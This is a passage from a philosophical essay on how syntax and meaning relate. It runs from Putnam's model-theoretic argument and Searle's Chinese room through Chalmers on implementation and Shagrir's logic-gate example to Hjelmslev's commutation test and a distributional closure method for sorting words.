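Putnam extended this result from set theory to language in general. Suppose someone formalised the whole of science and added the result of every measurement anyone will ever make. Measurements have limited precision and there are at most countably many of them, so a countable structure could still accommodate them all. So neither theory nor observation would single out the intended structure.

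A Platonist can reply that the mind grasps the intended structure directly, but Putnam found this faculty mysterious and scientifically unpersuasive. He preferred to say that understanding a sentence consists in mastering the procedures for verifying it, so speakers never have to single out a structure. He thought the mistake was to describe the whole use of a language and then treat its interpretation as still missing: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." His position rejects a central assumption of the interpretation view and comes close to the constitution view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam had come to reject the argument itself by 2015.

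Putnam also used these theorems to argue that an ideal scientific theory could not be false. If the theory is consistent, the completeness theorem gives it a structure in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then gives it such a structure of the same size as the world, assuming that the world is infinite and the theory implies this. If we match the structure's objects one-to-one with the things in the world and carry its relations over to those things, the theory is true of the world. David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) points out that the argument hardly needs such advanced mathematics. Any consistent theory has a structure, and the world can supply a copy of it if it contains enough things. A consistent theory could then be wrong only about how many things there are.

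### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis noted that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated this argument by half a century. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know the qualities of their own perceptions, but only the structure of whatever causes them. For example, a listener can know that the causes of high and low notes form a series, but not what varies along it.

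*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman 1928) explains "structure" with a map of who knows whom in a group. Each person is represented by a dot, and a line joins two dots if those people know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although the two are alike in no other way.

Newman's objection is that a collection of things has every structure its size allows. Take the claim that some relation links one of four objects to each of the other three and links no other pairs. Any of the four objects forms three pairs with the others, and the list of those pairs is such a relation. The claim could therefore be false only if there were not four objects. Someone who knows only that some relation gives the world a certain structure knows little more than how many things the world contains.

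One could object that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman answered by naming the four objects *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links *a* to each of the others and links no other pairs, so it is trivial but not just a list. Russell might then have insisted that the relation be an important one. But on his view we know only which things these relations link, so we cannot compare their importance. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, and scholars disagree about how to read it. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter's text lacks a crucial "not".

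Newman's conclusion applies only to claims that leave the relation unspecified. "These four people are related by acquaintance in this pattern" can easily be false, because it specifies the relation. If "some relation or other" replaces "acquaintance", the sentence loses almost all its content. The same freedom to choose relations has led philosophers to argue that one can map almost any physical system onto almost any computation.

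### Causal links

On the usual view of names, "Tom" refers to Tom because Tom, not Sam, has the right causal connection with people's use of the name. If so, the permuted interpretation is wrong. Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke had described how a name can keep its reference as it passes from one speaker to another.

Putnam nevertheless denied that this solves the problem, because putting a causal theory into the language "is just adding more theory". Suppose the language of Tom, Sam and Ann also contains names for its own names, the words "causes" and "refers to", and the sentence "A name refers to whatever causes its use". Extend π so that it leaves the names in place. "Causes" and "refers to" then both link Tom to the name "Tom" under the usual interpretation, and both link Sam to it under the permuted one. The sentence remains true, so adding it does not exclude the permuted interpretation.

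Lewis replied that an interpretation must *conform* to the causal constraint, not merely make a statement of that constraint true. Sam does not cause people's uses of "Tom", and reinterpreting the word "causes" does not change that. Button and Walsh agree that if causation does fix reference, the alternative reading of "causes" is a misreading.

This reply seems right, but it does not end the dispute, because any statement of the constraint uses words and a sceptic can always ask what makes those words refer. Lewis accepted that the defender cannot win under these rules and remarked that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". A correct account of reference can use words that refer because of the facts it describes.

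The causal constraint is harder to state than its status is to defend. Textbooks cause many people's beliefs about electrons, but "electron" does not refer to textbooks. Numbers are another difficulty, since they presumably cause nothing. A permutation that moves only numbers would leave every causal link between words and things intact, so the causal reply does not explain why "27" refers to 27.

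The interpretation view can accept causal constraints and still keep syntax separate from meaning. But then facts about speakers and their surroundings help select the mapping, and those facts appear in neither the syntax nor the list of true sentences.

### Natural properties

Lewis thought causal theories often work but not always, and was inclined to look for the missing constraint in the things referred to. Most collections of things are a jumble, but the metal things are similar in a way that does not depend on how anyone classifies them, and the silver things are even more so. Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, words refer to such *natural* classes. Under the permuted interpretation, "boy" applies to Sam and Ann but not to Tom, which is a less natural grouping.

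On this account, the best interpretation balances the naturalness of what words refer to against the truth of what people say. A word can still have an unnatural meaning if there is good reason for it. Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats are less natural because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and a random jumble is less natural still because its chain would be far longer. Lewis accepted that some words will not have a perfectly definite reference, since there is no exact way to weigh naturalness against truth.

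The proposal excludes many absurd interpretations. But Button compares it to an article of faith, because it is unclear how to tell how natural a property is, and nothing guarantees that a single interpretation will score best.

Williams argues that the naturalness constraint could select the wrong interpretation. By the completeness theorem, every consistent theory whose sentences can be listed is true in some structure made only of whole numbers. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák 2022) describes how Williams uses such an arithmetical interpretation, which is not a permutation of the intended one. If the world is complex enough and the language simple enough, the arithmetical interpretation could score better than the intended one, and people's words would then determinately refer to the wrong things. Naturalness is therefore probably at most part of an account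 of reference, which also needs something like causal links.

### Why relations do not escape the problem

The same problem arises for the constitution view if an expression has its meaning through its relations to other expressions, even though that view does not begin with bare symbols and then look for a mapping. The relations would have to be enough to determine the meaning, but isomorphic structures share all of them.

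Numbers are the best case for a purely relational account. In 1910 the philosopher Ernst Cassirer wrote that, on one theory of number, a number has a fixed value only through its position in the whole system. Set theorists have two standard ways of building the whole numbers. In one, each number is the set of all smaller numbers. In the other, each number after zero is the set containing only the number before it. The sets differ, but the arithmetic is the same. As the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965, all that matters for arithmetic is how the numbers follow one another.

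Logicians can describe that structure rather exactly with *second-order* axioms, which quantify over collections of numbers as well as numbers. First-order axioms cannot do this, because of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. The German mathematician Richard Dedekind proved that all structures satisfying the second-order axioms of arithmetic are isomorphic, provided that "every collection" really covers every collection. Putnam objected that the way people use the axioms does not fix this reading. A defender can reply, as Lewis did about causation, that the reading is how the axioms are to be interpreted, not another axiom to interpret.

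Even if that reply succeeds, Dedekind's theorem fixes the structure only up to isomorphism. Each copy has its own object in the position of 27. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposes that "27" refers to the position itself, but Button and Walsh ask why it should refer to that abstract thing and not another. We can perhaps ignore this question in arithmetic, since no sum depends on the answer, but it is harder to ignore for "Tom". Nobody who says "Tom" is talking about a teaspoon, even though a teaspoon can occupy Tom's position in a copy of the three-person structure.

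This problem is easy to confuse with a different one, in which two positions within the same structure are alike. Newman describes a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers. Each person knows exactly two others, who do not know each other. Who knows whom therefore does not distinguish A from anyone else in the group, and the group can be matched with itself in eight ways that preserve these relations. Rock, paper and scissors are alike in the same way if the only relation is "beats".

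More information can remove this internal ambiguity. If A is the only left-handed person, only two of the eight matchings remain, the one that leaves everyone in place and the one that swaps B with D. If B is also older than D, only the first remains. Each person now has a description that fits nobody else in the group.

The extra relations do not exclude copies elsewhere. If we colour A's dot red and draw an arrow from B's dot to D's on Newman's map, the map again has the same structure as the group. The push-through construction can copy any further relation in the same way. The permutation worked for Tom, Sam and Ann even though that example had no internal ambiguity, since Ann is the only one who is not a boy and Sam is the only one nobody likes.

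Natural properties can count against an interpretation whose relations are arbitrary lists, but not against one whose relations are as natural as the originals. For example, moving each name in the ring on to the next person leaves "knows" applying to the same pairs, so the relation is as natural as before. Causal links can help in both cases, since A and B have caused different uses of names, and so have people and dots.

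A defender of the constitution view can use such links by counting Tom himself, and people's dealings with him, as part of the practice that gives "Tom" its meaning. A sceptic can reinterpret any description of that practice, but the defender can reply, with Lewis, that the practice itself fixes the meaning, not a description of it. The defender can give this reply only if the practice includes more than relations among words, which is why people dispute whether a language model trained only on text can refer to anything.

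## Whether a physical system has a syntax before it is interpreted

Permuting Tom, Sam and Ann changed what the name "Tom" refers to, but nobody had to ask which marks were the name. That question is harder to avoid with a machine, because it contains voltages or moving parts, and something has to make some of its states count as symbols. According to the identification claim, facts about meaning play no part in making those states symbols.

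### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published his best-known argument in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules as a program would have nothing more to go on than he has, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding Chinese.

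The main premise is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) calls this a simple logical truth. The pq-system supports the premise if "syntax" means an alphabet and a few rules, since the same theorems can be read as being about addition or subtraction. But a program that can hold any conversation in Chinese has far more rules, and someone who thinks rules of use fix meaning will not find the premise obvious.

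A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system of person, rulebook and room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, objects that such replies never define understanding, and looks at the rulebook instead. People outside can ask for the product of any two numbers. No finite book can list all the answers, so the rulebook must contain a general method of multiplication. Choi concludes that syntax is enough for meaning wherever one can specify which outputs are correct. But specifying the correct outputs already requires an interpretation of the symbols, and the same symbols can have more than one interpretation, as in the pq-system.

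Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, proposes to turn semantics into syntax by adding the interpretations to the system as further markers. Relating a word to its meaning then consists of relating one marker to another. However, the added markers are themselves representations inside a mind or machine, so one can also ask what they stand for.

### Syntax as an observer's assignment

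All these arguments assume that the room and the computer at least have a syntax. In 1990 Searle gave up that assumption and said he should have seen the problem ten years earlier.

Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that reads and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A real computer contains no digits or tape, only physical states that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Almost any material can supply such states. Searle cites writers who describe logic gates that use 4 volts and 7 volts, gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and a Turing machine made of pigeons trained to peck. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but they are defined by a physical effect. On the textbook definition, something is a computer because 0s and 1s are assigned to its states, and its physics matters only insofar as it permits that assignment.

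Searle concluded that everything is a computer under some description. On this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He also concluded that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so a state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. He thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that no definition would make syntax a physical feature. Similarly, he argued, people might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but an object functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one.

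Preston explains how this extends the Chinese room argument. If thoughts have their contents whether or not anyone is observing, and computation exists only relative to observers, then computation cannot give thoughts their contents.

An observer-relative property need not be arbitrary. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle, 1997) points out that being a knife is relative to people's purposes, yet not just anything will serve as a knife. When Searle adds 2 and 2 in his head, he is calculating whether or not anyone observes him, but his calculator only undergoes electrical changes until someone reads them as a sum. A calculator has users to do this but a brain does not, and Searle argues that cognitive scientists tacitly put a user inside the brain. They may try to remove this user by dividing the task into simpler steps, so that multiplying 6 by 8 becomes repeated addition, and addition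 becomes operations on 0s and 1s, but even at the lowest level someone has to count a state as a 0.

### Whether telling symbols apart requires meaning

In the 1997 paper, reprinted in his collection *Consciousness and language* (2002), Searle added that nothing can be interpreted as syntax unless it is also interpreted as meaning something. He wrote that symbols have to symbolise something. This looks like a large concession to the constitution view.

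Even if a physical system has a syntax only when someone treats its parts as symbols, that syntax need not depend on meaning. Logicians regularly work with uninterpreted symbols, and anyone can derive theorems in the pq-system before deciding whether to read them as addition or subtraction. Searle could say that the hyphens already have a use, but a use is not yet a meaning. He also held that marks get both their syntax and their meaning from the contents of people's minds, "and not conversely".

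*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) quotes the sentence from the 2002 collection to support the view that syntax and semantics are interdependent. To apply a rule, a computer must identify each symbol and its position among the others, which requires what Havlík calls "minimal semantic contents". In Morse code, for example, no rule could apply unless a dot differed from a dash, and three dots from three dashes. Havlík answers the objection that meaning concerns something outside the symbol by arguing that a symbol must refer to itself before it can refer to anything else, and that richer meanings can then build on this minimal one.

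Havlík is right that there is no syntax without distinctions, but distinguishing things is not the same as giving them meanings. A vending machine tells coins apart by size and weight, and adding that each coin refers to itself explains nothing more. Self-reference also cannot explain what makes something a dot, since it must already be a dot before the dot can refer to itself. Even if syntax requires such minimal contents, it does not follow that syntax is enough for the rest of semantics, so the Chinese room argument is unaffected. Searle can tell all the characters apart and still does not know what they mean.

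The separator between letters, a detail Havlík sets aside, provides a better argument. In Morse code one dot is E, two dots are I and three dots are S, so three dots in a row can be S, EI, IE or EEE, depending on the pauses. The pulses alone do not determine how long a pause must be to end a letter. That depends on how operators send and receive, so use helps determine what the symbols are. But an operator can learn where letters end without understanding any of the messages, so the argument supports the constitution view only if the use that fixes the symbols also fixes their meaning.

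### Putnam's rock

Searle asserted without proof that his wall was running WordStar. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim, that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton has a finite list of states and rules for which state follows which, and an open system is one affected by its surroundings. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the proof for a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, without input.

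1. Observe the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state is never the same twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock, such as a moving planet, are always changing it slightly.
2. Group together all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. No two groups overlap, because no state recurs.
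3. Define a larger state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa*, exactly as the automaton goes through ABABABA.
5. The rock's state at one time, with the conditions at its boundary, determines what it does next. So its being in *a* causes it to go into *b*, and the other way round.

The same method works for any automaton and for any system whose states do not recur. It relies on the freedom Newman had noticed. If any collection of states may count as a single state, a long enough sequence of different states can have any pattern.

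Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the theory that having a mind consists in having the right functional organisation. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, a rock would have a mind. He made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because one cannot map a system's inputs and outputs arbitrarily. He argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, since only behaviour would matter.

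### Chalmers's answer

One could object that *a* and *b* are unnatural states, much as Lewis objected to unnatural interpretations. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states would defeat Putnam's argument, and objects instead to the causal claim in step 5. The rule "A is followed by B" requires that the rock *would* go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it had got there. Putnam's argument uses the conditions at the rock's boundary during the next minute as well as the present one. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have gone into a state in neither group. An automaton may also have a rule such as "C is followed by D" for states it never enters on this run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

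The rock matches a *trace*, the sequence of states from a single run. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, makes the related objection that, by Putnam's method, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on also "implements" any machine if one pairs each step with its number. The mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

Chalmers then improves Putnam's argument by supposing that the system contains a clock and a dial. The clock reliably goes through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever it is set. Each setting of the dial starts a separate sequence, and one can assign the automaton's unused states to these. All the required conditionals about what the system would do are then true. So any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems have both.

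He replies that automata without inputs are too trivial to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor. Inputs allow branching, and the clock and dial are then not enough, because they do the same thing whatever the input. But if the system also has a memory that records every input, it again implements any automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. For example, one device outputs zero whatever number it receives, and a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. If the first has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second's automaton, although it never tests a number for primality.

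Chalmers blames the fact that these states have no parts. He therefore proposes *combinatorial state automata*, in which a state is a list of components

$$[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$$

and there is a rule for how each component's next value depends on the present components and inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require.

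An automaton with ten components, each of which is 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. If we treat these as states without parts, we can choose a different group of physical states for each one. If we treat them as combinations of component values, we match each component to a region of the physical system and choose only 20 groups, two for each region. All 1,024 combinations must then change as the automaton's rules require. Hardly any systems will meet this requirement by accident, and Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't meet it for WordStar.

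The same condition gives Chalmers an answer to the Chinese room. Although Searle carries out the changes to the marks on the paper, the marks affect one another in a pattern quite distinct from the one in his brain. If the right organisation is enough for a mind, there should be two minds in the room. Chalmers accepts that this argument does not establish that organisation is enough.

### What the answer leaves open

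If every component stores the complete previous state, one can still choose a mapping that makes all the transitions correct. With three components, the storage must triple at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No real system could do this, but Chalmers thinks such a system would not be a true implementation even if it existed. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but does not say what "uniform" means. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place.

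*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. It is strange to think that transitions which never happen could affect whether a system is conscious, a puzzle that Chalmers credits to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, but such transitions do matter for syntax. A rule of the pq-system covers strings that nobody has written, so a system that merely matches one derivation does not have the rule.

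Searle would not be satisfied with Chalmers's answer, but they disagree less than it seems. Searle accepted that one might find a pattern in a brain that matches a program, but he denied that the pattern would be a computation without someone to interpret it. Chalmers replies that whether a system has the required causal organisation is an objective matter, even though most systems implement several automata and an observer can choose which to describe. The interpretation view requires roughly this kind of formal organisation, one that exists before anyone gives it a meaning. If a system has more than one, there is still the question of which is its syntax.

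This question also arises for neural networks. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate Chalmers's condition as causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a network to match interventions on a simpler algorithm. They still have to say which mappings between the two are allowed, because a theorem shows that any algorithm can be aligned with a neural network if the mapping is flexible enough.

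### One gate that computes two functions

In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir (2012) argues that the theories meant to block Putnam's conclusion still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. A single electronic gate with three voltage ranges can illustrate the problem. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Only "high" counts as 1 | "Middle" and "high" count as 1 |
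|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the fourth it is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Unlike Putnam's *a* and *b*, these groups are simple voltage ranges. Both descriptions also support all the required counterfactuals, because the table covers every possible input.

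A gate with only two ranges can be ambiguous in another way. If its output is high unless both inputs are low, it computes OR when high counts as 1 and AND when low counts as 1. This resembles reading the pq-system as addition or subtraction, since only the labels of the states change. With three ranges, a middle voltage and a high one are occurrences of the same symbol on the OR reading but of different symbols on the AND reading, which makes the three-range gate the harder case for the identification claim.

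### Computation with and without representation

Shagrir and the philosopher Mark Sprevak both conclude that what a system's states represent helps to determine which computation it performs. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects the two-range gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, a high input voltage represents pressure, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. The arm moves if either side is touched, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In another, low voltages represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. The arm moves only if both sides are touched, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. The gate is physically the same in both cases, so something outside it must make the difference. Shagrir argues that this is the content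 of the voltages, which on his account determines how to group physical states as well as how to label them.

This content need not resemble a thought. Dewhurst notes that Sprevak wants to avoid content that might require a cognitive agent, and that Sprevak's claim is about what makes a computation the one it is, not what causes the machine's behaviour.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) develops this into a general account. A computing system implements some formalism, some of its physical magnitudes represent things in a target domain such as its surroundings, and its inputs and outputs preserve certain relations in that domain. The first of these conditions is Chalmers's, which Shagrir treats as necessary but not sufficient. On this account, rocks and stomachs do not compute because their states do not represent anything.

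In *Computation without Representation* (2008), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that functional properties distinguish one computational state from another, and that an explanation of the mechanism can specify these properties without mentioning meaning. People may interpret the states, but their interpretation is not part of what makes them the states they are. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) adds that nearly any standard example of a computing system can be defined without mentioning representations. This also offers a way around Searle's dilemma between bare physics and an observer. Searle said that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumps. Similarly, a part of a machine or a brain might have the function of responding differently to high and low voltages, however anyone regards it.

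For the three-range gate, Piccinini can look at the components next to it. If they respond in one way to high voltages and in another to everything else, low and middle are functionally the same, and the gate computes AND. If they respond differently to each of the three ranges, Piccinini would say that the gate computes a function with three values, since systems usually perform the task that uses all the distinctions they can make. There are exceptions, because engineers often install a component that can do more than a particular use requires. The neighbouring components can be ambiguous too. If the arm stays almost still for a low output, moves moderately for a middle one and moves far for a high one, we can ask whether a moderate movement counts as moving. Some who share Piccinini's general approach therefore appeal to what the whole system does in its environment.

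Frances Egan, whose *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) Shagrir was discussing, also denies that content settles the matter. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan argues that the gate's response to given voltages depends on its own causal organisation. The relevant outside facts are about which voltages reach it, and these are also causal facts, not facts about what represents what. For Egan, describing the voltages as representing pressure is a "gloss" that may be useful but does not explain the arm's movement. Egan thinks that specifying what the gate does at each voltage fully determines the computation.

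Egan is probably right that the wiring is enough to explain the movement, but the voltage table is the same in both of Shagrir's arrangements, so it cannot explain why OR is the better description in one and AND in the other. Shagrir anticipated this difficulty. Egan wants the mathematical function a system computes to be part of the scientific theory. If the theory contains only the voltage table, then "OR" and "AND" are glosses as well.

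The example shows that a component's syntax can depend on its surroundings, but not that it depends on meaning. A defender of the interpretation view can accept this and specify the syntax of the whole arrangement, including wires and sensors, before assigning meanings. A defender of the constitution view can reply that, on many theories of representation, a voltage represents pressure because of its causal links to pressure and to the arm's movements. If those links also determine which voltages count as one symbol, they fix the symbol and its meaning together.

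## How contrasts between contexts could fix form and meaning together

In Shagrir's robot arm example, the same links may determine both which voltages count as one symbol and what that symbol represents. Linguists made a similar proposal about speech before electronic computers existed. They argued that a language divides sounds into units and experience into meanings at the same time, and that each division depends on the other. Later researchers left out experience and compared words only by the contexts in which they occur. Computers can carry out this comparison, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

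### Two sides of a sign

*Course in General Linguistics* (1916), by the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, rejects the idea that a language is a list of names for things. Saussure held that a sign unites a concept with a "sound-image", the mental imprint of a sound. He compared the two to the sides of a sheet of paper.

His reason, as Gastaldi (2021) explains in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, was that the units of a language do not come ready-made. People who hear an unfamiliar language cannot tell where one word ends and the next begins, and they often repeat its sounds incorrectly. Japanese speakers, for example, tend to hear the English r and l as the same sound. So something besides the sounds must determine how to divide them into units.

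For Saussure, the other factor is a second system with divisions of its own. Suppose a learner of English at first hears no difference between "plead" and "bleed". "Plead" goes with speeches in court and "bleed" with cuts and blood, and this difference helps the learner separate p from b. Gastaldi adds that words can help divide up experience. Someone who sees no important difference between two watercourses may start to see one after learning that English speakers call the first a river and the second a stream.

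On this account, a unit depends on its contrasts with other units, so even a missing sound can mark one. In Czech, *žena* means "woman", and *ženu* and *ženy* are other forms of the same word. The form *žen*, which means "of women", has no ending, and speakers recognise it by its contrast with the forms that have one.

Kracht also treated a sign as a pair of an expression and a meaning, but he took each from a set that already existed, whereas Saussure thought neither set exists before the pairing.

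### The commutation test

The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev turned this idea into a procedure, the *commutation test*. In *Glossematics and Contemporary Linguistic Theory*, a handout for lectures in Texas in 1961, he explained that a language has an *expression plane* and a *content plane*. A linguist replaces an item on one plane with another that could occur in the same position, and checks whether this can change anything on the other plane. If it can, the two items are separate units of the language; otherwise, they are variants of one unit.

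| Replacement | Language | Change on the other plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sound s by z | English | yes, "seal" becomes "zeal" | two units |
| the sound s by z | Danish | none | variants of one unit |
| the content "he" by "she" | English | yes, a different pronoun | two units |
| the content "he" by "she" | Finnish | none, the pronoun is *hän* for both | variants of one unit |

Whether two sounds contrast can depend on their position. English distinguishes s from z, but the plural ending in "cats" is an s only because it follows a t, so the contrast disappears there.

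Hjelmslev distinguished the *form* of the content, which is the set of divisions a language makes, from its *substance*, the material it divides. For example, Finnish speakers can tell men from women, but Finnish pronouns do not divide that material by sex. The expression plane also has a form and a substance, and its substance can be sound or writing.

*On the Preparation of a Text*, a typescript among Hjelmslev's papers, gives a Danish example in which one sound can belong to two different units. *Han* ("he") and *ham* ("him") differ in both their last consonant and their vowel. In *han bor i København* ("he lives in Copenhagen"), the n can become an m because a b follows, but the vowel stays the same. The typescript treats this m as an occurrence of the unit n. The sound alone does not determine which unit it belongs to, just as the middle voltage of the three-range gate did not determine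 whether it was a 0 or a 1.

The typescript also shows that the two planes do not match part by part. The word "boy" has three letters and its content has three parts (young, male and human), but no letter stands for any of these parts. So form and meaning cannot be inseparable in the sense that every piece of form has its own piece of meaning. At most, they are connected at the level of whole signs and of the two systems of contrasts.

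For speech sounds, the commutation test is a serious argument against the identification claim. Whether s and z are one unit or two depends on whether swapping them can change a word's meaning. A defender of the interpretation view can call such a change mere evidence that they are two units, but it is hard to say what further fact it would be evidence for. However, the test requires very little information about meaning. A linguist can ask a speaker whether "seal" and "zeal" mean the same thing without learning what either word means. The test therefore suggests that a unit of sound depends on *differences* in meaning, not on any particular meaning.

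### Sentence patterns as signs

Signs can be of any size. According to the typescript, they include suffixes, sentences and whole stories. Construction grammar, which linguists have developed since the 1980s, extends this idea to sentence patterns. A *construction* is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or function. Construction grammarians hold that a speaker's knowledge of grammar consists of such pairings, from prefixes and idioms to sentence patterns.

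In a well-known example from the American linguist Adele Goldberg, someone sneezes a napkin off a table. The verb "sneeze" normally has no object, and its meaning does not include moving anything. Goldberg concluded that the idea of causing something to move comes from the sentence pattern, which consists of a subject, a verb, an object and a phrase such as "off the table". The same pattern occurs in "She pushed the box into the corner".

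Construction grammar conflicts with the autonomy of syntax because it has no separate set of meaningless rules for building sentences. But a theory can pair forms with meanings without making either depend on the other. A linguist who defines a "subject" as the phrase that agrees with the verb can recognise Goldberg's pattern without knowing what it means, whereas a definition that mentions who does what to whom makes the pattern's form depend on meaning.

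### Harris's distributional method

The American linguist Zellig Harris tried to find the units of a language without relying on meaning. He recorded each element's distribution, or all the surroundings in which it occurs. Gastaldi describes how Harris treated the k sounds in "car", "key" and "doctor", which differ slightly. Each occurs only in surroundings where the others do not, so Harris counted them as variants of a single unit.

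Used alone, this rule would give wrong results. English has the h sound only at the beginning of a syllable and the ng sound only at the end, so they never share surroundings either, yet linguists count them as separate units. The commutation test cannot separate them, because neither can take the other's place. *On the Preparation of a Text* mentions a theory that also requires the variants of a unit to sound alike. Harris preferred whichever grouping gave the best description of the language as a whole.

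In 1954 Harris wrote that a distributional description of a language is complete without bringing in its history or meaning, which is a strong form of autonomy. But he allowed that a regularity in distribution might be "due to meaning" in one sense. He therefore left room for meaning to produce distribution, and did not claim that distribution produces meaning.

Language model researchers often cite Harris for the *distributional hypothesis*, the claim that a word's contexts determine its meaning, or at least correlate strongly with it. Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021), in *The calculus of language*, describe this as a simplified version of the theory that Saussure and Hjelmslev developed. That theory distinguishes *syntagmatic* relations, between items that occur together, from *paradigmatic* relations, between items that could replace one another. For example, choosing p or m, then e or a,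 then t or n gives eight English words, including "pet" and "man". In "pet", the p has a syntagmatic relation to the e and a paradigmatic relation to the m that could have replaced it.

Words that are similar in meaning tend to have the same neighbours, but they need not appear near each other. In a large corpus of American English, Gastaldi found "my" in 8,665 of the 316,928 short stretches of text around "house", and "bungalow" in only three. Yet "house" is similar in meaning to "bungalow", not to "my". The word vectors for "my" and "house" have a similarity of 0.04, where vectors pointing in the same direction score 1.

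### From words to contexts and back

An operation called closure makes this comparison of contexts exact. In an example with four words and four contexts, the relation R holds between a word and a context if English speakers would normally put that word in the context's gap.

| | the _ runs | a _ sleeps | the cat _ | a dog _ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | yes | no | no |
| dog | yes | yes | no | no |
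| runs | no | no | yes | yes |
| sleeps | no | no | yes | yes |

R gives two functions. One takes a set of words A to the contexts that all of them fit, and the other takes a set of contexts B to the words that fit all of them:

$$R^*(A) = \{c : R(w,c) \text{ for every } w \in A\}$$

$$R_*(B) = \{w : R(w,c) \text{ for every } c \in B\}$$

Applying one function after the other gives the closure of a set of words.

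1. Start with the set {cat}. This word fits "the _ runs" and "a _ sleeps".
2. Find every word that fits both of these contexts. The result is {cat, dog}, the closure of {cat}.
3. Repeat the procedure with {cat, dog}. The two words share the same two contexts, which lead back to the same two words.

The sets always stop changing after one round trip. Let B be the contexts that the words in A share, and let A⁺ be all the words that fit every context in B. A⁺ contains A, and adding words to a set cannot add to the contexts they all share, so the words in A⁺ share no contexts outside B. By definition they all fit every context in B, so they share exactly those contexts, and going back from B gives A⁺ again.

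A stable pair of this kind is a *formal concept*. One is {cat, dog} with the contexts "the _ runs" and "a _ sleeps". Starting from "runs" gives another, {runs, sleeps} with the contexts "the cat _" and "a dog _". The words "cat" and "runs" share no context, and every word trivially fits all the contexts in an empty set, so the closure of {cat, runs} is all four words. No word fits all four contexts, so the empty set of words is also stable, which brings the total to four concepts.

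The procedure has separated nouns from verbs without anyone labelling them, and neither side of a concept comes before the other. But it cannot distinguish "cat" from "dog" or "runs" from "sleeps". It also cannot distinguish the contexts "the _ runs" and "a _ sleeps", because the same words fit both.

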